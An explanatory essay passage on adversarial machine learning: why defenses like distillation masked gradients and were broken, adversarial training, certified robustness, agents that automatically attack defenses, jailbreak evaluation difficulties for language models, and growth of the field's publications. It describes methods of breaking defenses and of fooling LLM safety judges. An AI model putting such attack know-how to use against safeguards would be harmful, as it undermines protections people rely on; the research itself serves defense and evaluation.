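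The attack failed because its gradient had disappeared. If an ordinary network with two classes scores the right one 5 points higher, it gives the wrong one a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs a gap of 500 points to express the same confidence. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the probability of the wrong class becomes e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero, and an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged.

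Resetting the temperature cannot remove adversarial examples, because dividing every score by 100 leaves the largest one the largest, and the network gives the same label at either temperature. Training on softer labels might still have moved the decision boundary away from the images, but the attack's failure was not evidence that it had.

Carlini and Wagner tested this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). To make a network choose a class t, their attack minimizes

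‖δ‖² + c·max(largest score of any other class − z_t, 0).

The attack uses the scores rather than the probabilities, so its gradients don't vanish when the softmax saturates. The constant c balances keeping the change small against reaching the new label, as in Szegedy and colleagues' search. The attack succeeded on every image tested, against both distilled and ordinary networks.

### Gradient masking

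Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defense hides or distorts the gradients that attacks use without removing the adversarial examples. Defenses can mask gradients in several other ways, often unintentionally.

A defense can hide the gradient by rounding the input, for example by setting every pixel to the nearest of 16 brightness levels. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the rounded image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker how to change the pixels. But the rounded image looks much like the original, so the attacker can run the real defense forward and then compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction.

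Another way is to add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. But the attacker can average the gradient over many draws and look for a change that works for most of them, as the road sign researchers did with photographs from different angles.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers claimed resistance to white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not depend on masked gradients.

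In 2017, Carlini and Wagner also bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and in 2022, Croce and colleagues tested nine defenses that adapt to each input. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They say the 2018 test broke eight defenses, but Athalye and his co-authors reported seven.

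### Thirteen more defenses

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published detailed guidelines for testing a defense in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and by 2020 adaptive attacks had become the accepted standard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defenses came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences.

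In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay published the same week, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". He did find better evaluation habits. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, while earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. However, the adaptive attacks were too weak, and the defenses, like earlier ones, failed because they made gradient descent difficult. Their designers knew about gradient masking and argued at length that their results did not depend on it, but Carlini wrote that they did in every case.

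Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate and teach, not as a random sample, so the result does not imply that every defense published in those years was broken. It does show that acceptance at a leading conference was poor evidence of robustness, even when the paper included an adaptive attack.

Researchers can detect some bad tests without designing a new attack. If a classifier still scores well above chance when the budget is large enough to turn any photograph plain gray, the attack must be failing. An attack of many steps should also do at least as well as a single step, and an attacker who can read the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor and colleagues made this debugging more systematic by defining six indicators that a program can compute while an attack runs and matching them with fixes.

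AutoAttack, the standard suite that RobustBench uses, makes weak testing less likely. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four. One attack searches at random and needs no gradient, so a masked gradient alone can't stop it. But the suite is fixed, and a new defense can still defeat it, so RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The table shows three cases in which researchers added a component to a model that was already robust. One of the two components, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The other treats part of the network as a differential equation with stable solutions.

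| Added component and underlying model | Model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable differential equation, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case, the component appeared to make the model more robust when tested with AutoAttack, but under attacks adapted to the component, the model was slightly less robust with it than without it. MeanSparse would rank first by AutoAttack's figures.

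Weaker defenses lost much more. A network that keeps only the most active units in each layer, published at ICLR in 2020, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under more persistent attacks. Two other defenses, published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, scored below 0.3%, compared with 0% for a network with no defense.

### Why reviewers accepted broken defenses

Carlini's 2020 essay gave three reasons why broken defenses get published. First, testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning who are not used to thinking like an attacker. Second, there were too few qualified reviewers, since the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between fifty and a hundred papers on defenses. Third, with so many submissions, some broken defenses are likely to be accepted even if reviewers rarely miss a flaw. If a conference receives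 75 broken defenses, and each has a 3% chance of getting only reviewers who miss the flaw, the conference has about a 90% chance of accepting at least one.

Carlini's third reason is that researchers who have spent six months on a defense gain nothing by breaking it, because conferences seldom accept negative results. He didn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose; designing a strong attack takes time, and nobody required researchers to do it.

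Reviewers also wanted defenses that achieved high accuracy under every threat model. Carlini argued that papers claiming this were almost always wrong, and that sound papers on defenses for a narrower threat model were rejected. This preference would favor mistaken papers even if reviewers were no worse than in other fields, because testing a defense with a weak attack gives a higher robust accuracy than testing it with a strong one.

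Researchers also have little incentive to break other people's defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues write that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so papers on attacks tend to break many at once or identify a new kind of failure. Many defenses have therefore probably never been tested independently.

Reviewers' training does not fully explain why broken defenses were published. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is a leading computer security conference, and its reviewers should be used to thinking about attackers. In 2024 it accepted a defense that simple attacks could break, according to *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024). The code for testing the defense had a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Carlini added that the defense paper contained mathematically impossible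 claims and that its own figures showed the test had gone wrong. When he told the researchers about the bug, they proposed a new component to stop the attack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up much better. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss on unaltered examples. Mądry and colleagues instead minimize the average of the worst loss within the budget:

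min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximum by choosing the most damaging change δ for each image, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing one set of weights for all images. Wald's statistician also planned for an opponent's best move, as did Dalvi and colleagues in designing their spam filter, but here both sides can use gradients.

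Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a random change within the budget and repeat this step ten times:

δ ← proj(δ + α·sign(∇L)).

The gradient is with respect to the pixels, α is 2/255, and "proj" returns any pixel that has moved more than 8/255 from its original value to that limit. For example, a pixel that is already 7/255 brighter than the original and moves up by 2/255 ends at 8/255 brighter, not 9/255. The training algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten extra gradient calculations make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

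Adversarial training measures the loss at the worst point the attack can find near each example, not just at the example. It doesn't guarantee robustness at nearby points the attack misses, or against changes outside the chosen norm and budget.

Progress since 2018 has been steady but slow. The table lists the CIFAR-10 model from each selected year that was most robust to changes of up to 8/255, according to RobustBench's April 2026 ranking.

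| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best defended model misclassifies about 6% of ordinary images and at least 26% under attack. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so better training can improve both, even if the trade-off between them persists. An ordinary network in the same ranking has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, only about one percentage point higher than that of the best defended model.

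### Certified robustness

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input. A later attack can't overturn a correct proof, so certification avoids the cycle of defenses being claimed robust and then broken. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

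The designers of one model on RobustBench proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of the test images correctly under any allowed change, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true accuracy under the worst allowed changes must lie between these figures, which differ by only 40 images in 10,000. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is 44.73%, less than half that of the best models trained without such proofs. Proofs usually require a network simple enough to analyze, or training that keeps the calculated bounds tight, and either can reduce accuracy.

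Randomized smoothing doesn't require analyzing the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs any classifier f on them, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy.

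An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the probability of the label can't change greatly. In the worst case it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This happens when the noisy copies that get the label lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight toward it. The label stays the most common one as long as its probability is above one half, which gives the guaranteed radius

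‖δ‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The result doesn't depend on how f works or on what the attacker knows.

The defender estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, often 100,000, because she can't calculate it exactly. She uses a cautious lower limit for p, but the certificate still has a small, known chance of being wrong. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise therefore allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognize.

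Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet photographs for changes with an L2 length below 0.5. That was a large advance for networks of this size, but the guarantee covers only very small changes. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, moves each color value by a third of one brightness step.

Smoothing also suits some norms better than others. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1.74. To cover that length with p = 0.99, a defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.75, three-quarters of the range from black to white. Few classifiers could identify 99% of the noisy copies correctly at that level.

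### Scale and the limits of the benchmark

If adversarial training works but leaves a large gap, larger models and more data might close it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images, made by seven versions of image generators. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

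N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

The formula helped the researchers match the robustness of the previous best method with 20% less training computation. Their largest model set the record of about 74% after training on 300 million artificial images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. This result supports Schmidt and colleagues' view that robust classifiers need far more data.

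The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their record model took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of nearly a billion and its exact value is unreliable. It is stronger evidence for the general conclusion that scale alone is an impractical solution. The researchers expect more progress from better training algorithms and network designs.

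The researchers estimated from a small study that people also score only about 90% on the attacked images, since roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. A blurry picture of a horse, 32 pixels wide, can stop looking like a horse when each pixel's value changes by up to 8 steps. The benchmark still counts "horse" as the right answer, so a classifier that saw exactly what people see would lose points.

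The altered images came from attacks on a robust network. Other researchers have found that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. The finding lowers the highest score worth aiming for from 100% to about 90%, which leaves about 16 of the 26 missing points unexplained.

### A dispute over a multi-resolution ensemble

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* reported results close to the record without adversarial training. Its defense gives the network several versions of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts. The paper compares this to the tiny involuntary movements of the human eye.

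The defense also takes predictions from several layers of the network, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" may leave earlier layers predicting "dog". It combines these predictions using a rule inspired by auctions, so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose the score for "dog" minus the score for "car" is 2, 2 and −10 in three layers, because the attacker has concentrated on the third. The mean difference is −2, so averaging would give "car", but the median is 2, which gives "dog". The full rule also rescales the scores before it takes the median or a similar value chosen by rank.

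Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy against AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also found that attacks on their model tended to produce recognizable features of the target class, which they took as a sign that the model saw images more as people do.

In November, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) replied with *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They argued that the random noise and the way of combining layers masked the gradients, and reported an adaptive attack that reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

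This time the defender found an error in the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had changed images by more than the permitted 8/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255, but each round started from the image altered in the previous round, not from the original. The total change could therefore grow to 160/255, and in one published example it reached 83/255, which is easily visible. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior researcher on the attack, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

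Zhang and colleagues then corrected the attack to stay within the proper budget, and it still reduced robust accuracy to about 11% and 14% on the two datasets. Fort pointed out that they had attacked a simpler demonstration version of the defense. He tested a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of a large network, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100.

Fort was right that the near-zero result was invalid, and the defense may retain some robustness. But his figure also comes from an attack, so it is an upper bound on robustness that a better attack could lower. If his figure was not far above 20%, it also contradicts the original 48%. The corrected result supports Zhang and colleagues' main claim that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the defense's robustness.

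Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same labels as the model, calling the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain. Two images and a limited choice of labels are weak evidence, though Bartoldson and colleagues' study supports the general point. If about a tenth of the altered images here also no longer looked like their original subjects, that would still explain only a small part of the fall from 48%.

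### AI agents that attack defenses

Few people are skilled at breaking defenses, so it would help if software could do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models can break defenses on their own. They started with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them to 1,652 that seemed to concern defenses, then to 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of that code still didn't run after a few hours' work. The benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a course on testing defenses.

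An agent, a language model that can write and run programs, receives a defense's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered versions of the images within the budget. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. The researchers divided the work into four steps. The table shows how far the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with the 51 research implementations.

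| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures occurred before the attack had properly begun, often because the agent couldn't adapt messy research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Masked gradients stopped many of the other attempts. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixels, which has a slope but gives no information about the class.

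Agents did much better on the teaching versions. One based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 (75%), but only 13% of the research implementations according to the paper's text, or 17% according to a caption. The underlying defenses are similar, so the gap probably comes mostly from differences in the code.

Scores rose within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching versions. No later scores seem to have been published, and these probably understate what agents can do now, since much stronger models have come out.

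An agent's failure to break a defense, like any failed attack, does not prove that the defense is strong. A successful attack is not conclusive either, because the researchers simplified some defenses or may have chosen poor settings for them. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defenses in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. If agents become reliable, designers and reviewers could use them to test defenses before publication, which would ease the shortage of qualified testers that Carlini described in 2020.

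### Harder problems with language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Two of the co-authors, Carlini and Tramèr, have long experience of testing image defenses.

A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces harmful text, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". There is also no natural limit on the attacker's input. In attacks on image classifiers, researchers limit how much the image can change, because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog is not an interesting attack. For jailbreaks, they usually allow any input, because a model should refuse to give dangerous instructions whatever the request looks like. This makes it hard to exclude trivial attacks, such as asking the model to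 repeat harmful text that the attacker typed.

Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model. Studying this would be pointless for an image classifier, because anyone who can change the weights can make it inaccurate. But designers of a language model with public weights may want its safeguards to survive retraining. Testing whether they do means searching over the weights as well as the inputs, and there may be a thousand times as many weights as inputs.

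Finding the worst input is also harder for language models than for image classifiers, because words can't be changed by small amounts in the direction of the gradient as pixel values can. Researchers often replace the vague goal of harmful output with a precise one, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. Even then, in the work that Rando and colleagues cite, people working by hand found better attacks than automated methods did. Without an automatic way to find the worst input, defenders can't easily train against it or learn how far measured robustness is from true robustness. Later tests have shown that the original evaluations of some language-model defenses overstated their robustness too.

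Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge may count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and an attacker may be able to fool it. A defense that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request also counts as perfectly safe by this standard, so usefulness has to be measured too. That is difficult because no single test set gives a measure comparable to a classifier's clean accuracy.

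Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment on the same system. If an attack works in March but fails in June, the company may have built a better defense or may only have added a filter for the published examples.

Rando and colleagues' title goes further than their argument. Progress can be real even when it is hard to measure, and in the paper's summary they warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". Their comparison with images is harder to dismiss, because researchers accepted broken defenses for years even though the image problem had a precise goal, a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change the image, and attacks that anyone could rerun.

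## How the number of publications grew and what it measures

From 2019 to September 2025, Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. Biggio cited it in his 2025 lecture as evidence that machine learning security had "boomed". The list is the best-known count of the field's output, though it covers evasion, not poisoning or attacks on privacy. The number of papers may also have little to do with how much more robust classifiers became.

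### Counts of papers on arXiv

The papers on Carlini's list come from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In a reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the full list at "1000+" papers. In 2017, Biggio and Roli wrote that arXiv had received more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. Their count appears in a footnote to a sentence about countermeasures, so it may leave out papers that only describe attacks.

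The list had 13,697 entries when the updates stopped, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the Japanese university then continued the list with an automatic classifier, which had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026.

| Period | Source of the count | Papers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to 2017 | Biggio and Roli | more than 150 | more than 75 |
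| Up to November 2019 | Carlini's list | more than 1,000 | – |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | Carlini's list | about 12,700 | about 2,200 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | Waseda's classifier | 2,806 | about 2,900 |

The latest publication rate is about a third higher than the average for the previous six years. The midpoints of the two periods are 3.4 years apart, so if the two counting methods are comparable, the rate grew by about 9% a year.

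That is much slower than before. Between November 2019 and September 2025 the list grew almost 14-fold, or 57% a year. At that rate, the next fifty weeks would have added about 7,400 papers instead of 2,806. The starting figure of "1000+" is vague, but even if the list already had 2,000 entries in 2019, the same calculation gives about 5,100. Exponential growth at the old rate has almost certainly ended, because otherwise Waseda's classifier would have to be missing nearly half of the relevant papers, or more.

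Narrower counts suggest that the rapid growth ended around 2021. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) reports that publications on adversarial learning increased fivefold between 2018 and 2023, or about 38% a year. *SoK* (2022), a review of security research on autonomous driving, found 53 papers since 2017 and described the growth as exponential. But *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reports that papers on attacks against tabular data, such as rows in a spreadsheet, increased until 2021 and then leveled off. Autonomous driving and tabular data are small specialties, so the date is uncertain.

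### How the classifier affects the count

Waseda's classifier resembles the spam filter in the stock-tip example. It represents a paper by the words it contains, giving less weight to words that appear in many papers, and uses a linear model to calculate the probability that the paper belongs on Carlini's list. Waseda includes every paper with a probability of at least 40%. On papers held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, meaning that if one paper is picked at random from Carlini's list and one from outside it, the classifier gives the listed paper the higher score 99.8% of the time.

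Even such a good classifier can include many papers by mistake, because unrelated papers far outnumber relevant ones. If 10,000 unrelated papers appeared in a month and the classifier wrongly accepted 0.5% of them, that would add 50 papers to a monthly total that was 226 in August 2026.

Some of the August titles look doubtful. One paper, with a score of 73%, uses machine learning to detect SQL injection. That is machine learning for security, and it counts as adversarial machine learning only if somebody also attacks the model. Another paper, with a score of 71%, is about recognizing machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

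The classifier may also miss relevant papers, since it learned from papers published up to 2025 and looks for similar vocabulary. None of the 21 August papers that scored 96% or more mentions a text-only language model in its title, while at least 13 lower-scoring papers name jailbreaks or prompt injection. If researchers invent new attacks and new words for them, some of their papers will probably score below 40%. The count could therefore overstate the number of papers on the older subject of adversarial examples and still understate the total for the whole field.

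The NIST taxonomy gives a larger number because it also covers poisoning and privacy. Its figure of 11,354 references between 2021 and July 2024 is about 3,200 a year, compared with 2,200 on Carlini's list.

### Output by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts articles from many databases in its Research Almanac. For 2019 to 2024, it found 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning with at least one author in China, or 27% of the total. This implies a total of about 33,000, and the figures for the United States and India imply nearly the same total. The annual average of about 5,500 is two and a half times that of Carlini's list, probably because the Almanac includes articles that never appeared on arXiv and articles about attacks other than evasion.

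The table shows six of the ten most productive countries. The last column is calculated from ETO's list of the most cited tenth of each year's articles.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Change, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of its articles in the most cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | +105% | 25.9 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | +395% | 11.7 | 5% |
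| United Kingdom | 1,405 | +23% | 35.0 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | +89% | 39.8 | 20% |
| Singapore | 641 | +119% | 44.9 | 22% |

If each country's output changed by the same amount every year, China and the United States each produced about 1,000 articles in 2019. In 2024 China produced about 2,000 and the United States about 960. India rose from about 220 to 1,070 over the same period, passing the United States.

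Citations per article are a poor way to compare India with the other five countries because many of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. The last column avoids this by comparing articles from the same year, and India's share is still well below the others'. Citations are only a rough measure of quality, but India's rapid growth added fewer influential papers than the article count suggests.

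The Almanac assigns articles to topics using statistical models and text searches, and ETO's *Documentation* describes the results as estimates. An article with authors in China and Australia counts once for each country. The Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made it difficult for ETO to get data on publications in Chinese. China's real output is therefore higher than the table shows. But the table could overstate China's growth if Chinese researchers now publish in English what they once published in Chinese.

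Some articles may not belong to the field, such as any on generative adversarial networks. Nvidia, which is well known for its work on those networks, has 32 articles that average 239 citations each, more than twice the average of any other company in ETO's top ten. A few famous papers on image generation could produce such an average. This only hints that such papers were included, and it doesn't show how many.

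### Growth compared with cybersecurity and AI

Researchers are publishing more in most technical fields, so part of the increase is not specific to adversarial machine learning. ETO publishes the same kind of figures for cybersecurity, with a total of about 258,000 articles.

| Field | China | India | United States | Ten most productive countries (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | +105% | +395% | −9% | about +70% |
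| Cybersecurity | +40% | +87% | +1% | about +30% |

The estimates in the last column again assume steady change within each country, and they count international articles more than once. They imply growth of about 11% a year for adversarial machine learning and 5% to 6% for cybersecurity. The 11% is close to the 9% from the arXiv lists, although the methods and periods differ.

The field's growth looks modest compared with other parts of AI. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that between 2019 and 2024, research on autonomy grew by 165%, on AI in medicine by 213% and on large language models by 886%. ETO picked these topics as notable, so they probably grew faster than AI as a whole. But AI in medicine alone makes up about a tenth of all AI research, with nearly 200,000 of roughly two million articles. Adversarial machine learning accounts for less than 2%, and these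 figures are no evidence that its share is rising.

China's rise is part of a wider pattern in AI research. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) found that China's output of AI papers and its share of the world total both rose rapidly between 2013 and 2022, while American output grew steadily but lost share. American articles on adversarial machine learning fell by 9% even though American research on AI was growing. Over the same years, American output on autonomy rose by 28%. American researchers may have left adversarial machine learning, or they may be doing similar work on language models under names such as "AI safety", which the Almanac treats as a separate topic.

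### Why the field grew

The spread of deep learning is the best-supported explanation, because research on attacks usually began soon after people started using a new kind of model. The earliest of the 53 papers on autonomous driving appeared in 2017, and in it Lu and colleagues argued that there was no need to worry. Zhang (2026) likewise writes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that every newly deployed language model or interface gives researchers something else to attack, and cites a surge of papers on membership inference after the release of the GPT models.

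Adversarial machine learning was easy to enter because experiments needed few resources. An attack on a small image classifier requires only a trained model, a public dataset and an ordinary graphics card, so a university group can do the work without a company's resources. The authorship figures fit this explanation. The ten organizations with the most articles in the Almanac are all universities or research academies, nine in China and one in Singapore, while the ten most productive companies together account for at most 2.5% of the total. But the early experiments also needed few resources. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov needed only 100 images of digits for each SVM they poisoned in 2012, so ease of entry doesn't explain why so many groups entered the field after 2014.

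Some research on language models has become expensive. To measure the effect of poisoned data properly, researchers need to train one model with it and another without it. Rando and colleagues point out that a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Typing a jailbreak into a chatbot costs almost nothing, so rising costs may push researchers toward attacks on models that are already trained.

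Shared software also made papers quicker to write. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) recommends three collections of attacks: CleverHans, Foolbox from the Bethge Lab, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which also includes defenses. Researchers can test a new defense against a standard attack from one of these libraries instead of programming the attack themselves. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) lists 26 authors from 17 institutions, including Google Brain, the security company Symantec and universities on three continents. Such a large group suggests that demand already existed, so the libraries probably sped up growth that had other causes.

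Libraries also spread mistakes. Biggio reported in his lecture that widely used libraries contained faulty versions of projected gradient descent, the attack that most researchers use to test defenses. An error in a library can make every defense tested with it look stronger than it is.

The effect of public funding is harder to assess because none of the publication counts connects papers to grants. The US defense research agency DARPA paid for work on defenses through a program called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). American output fell between 2019 and 2024 while Chinese and Indian output rose, so GARD can't explain most of the worldwide increase, though it may have kept American output from falling further.

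Language models have probably led to more papers on attacks and defenses, while moving some papers out of the count for adversarial machine learning. Papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection now appear regularly on Waseda's list. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* links the leveling off after 2021 to growing interest in large general-purpose models and generative AI. The Almanac found more than 130,000 articles on language models, about four times as many as on adversarial machine learning. If even 5% of them concern attacks or defenses and ETO has not also counted them under adversarial machine learning, the field is about a fifth larger than ETO's count.

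### Attacks, defenses and the conferences that publish them

A count of all papers doesn't show how many are about defenses. Zhang examined the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defenses, or 1.24 attack papers for each defense paper. In another 21 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 where it could be calculated and ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

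These averages can't establish the field's overall ratio of attack papers to defense papers, because they depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. A review of black-box attacks cited 34 attack papers for every defense paper, while reviews of certified robustness and differential privacy cited mostly defenses. The labels also involve judgment. Zhang counts methods for avoiding face recognition as attacks, but someone who alters a photograph to escape surveillance would call the method a defense.

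The differences between conferences are more informative.

| Conferences | Discipline | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, NDSS, CCS | Security | 1.95 to 3.50 |
| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI | Machine learning and AI | 0.71 to 0.95 |
| CVPR, ICCV, ECCV | Computer vision | 4.64 to 17.00 |

Other counts support the contrast between security and machine learning. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers on evasion at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers from three years of the six leading computer vision and machine learning conferences. About 74% of those at machine learning conferences dealt with defenses, compared with 40% at computer vision conferences. The computer vision conferences therefore had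 at most 1.5 attack papers per defense paper. Zhang's ratios for computer vision are far higher, probably because of the reviews he chose.

Security conferences still mostly accept papers that show how a system fails, while machine learning conferences accept more papers that try to improve one.

Zhang argues that attack papers are easier to publish because they have less to prove. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model under one set of conditions, but a defense has to withstand every attack within its threat model, including ones not yet invented. It must also keep the model accurate and fast enough to use. Defenses can also cost more. For example, researchers can extract a neural network by measuring a chip's physical signals with fairly accessible laboratory equipment, but preventing this may require new hardware.

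Companies also have little reason to publish their defenses. Zhang quotes a review that was "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model extraction. Such defenses may exist unpublished, so the literature could make deployed systems look less protected than they are.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* blames reviewers as well. It argues that early failures have made them too suspicious, and describes a defense that ICLR rejected in 2020. One reviewer called it "merely a clever version of gradient masking", although no one had shown a working attack on it. Reviewers can be too suspicious and still accept broken defenses, as Carlini complained leading conferences kept doing, if they can't reliably tell a good defense from a bad one. The suspicion was reasonable, given how many defenses had failed because of gradient masking, but it doesn't show which defenses are broken,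 as a working attack does.

Zhang concludes that the field should do more to reward research on defenses. He also considers the objection that a new field has to understand its threats before it can deal with them. That objection is stronger for AI agents, which are recent, than for small changes to images, which researchers have studied since 2013. But more papers on defenses would not help much if researchers tested the new defenses as poorly as they tested many earlier ones.

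### "Small progress" after twenty years

Near the end of his 2025 lecture, Biggio summed up research on machine learning security as "still small progress after 20+ years", which he attributed to the difficulty of reliable evaluation. His assessment deserves attention because he would benefit from a more flattering one. However, it refers to the classic toy problems, such as small changes to images, and not to every application.

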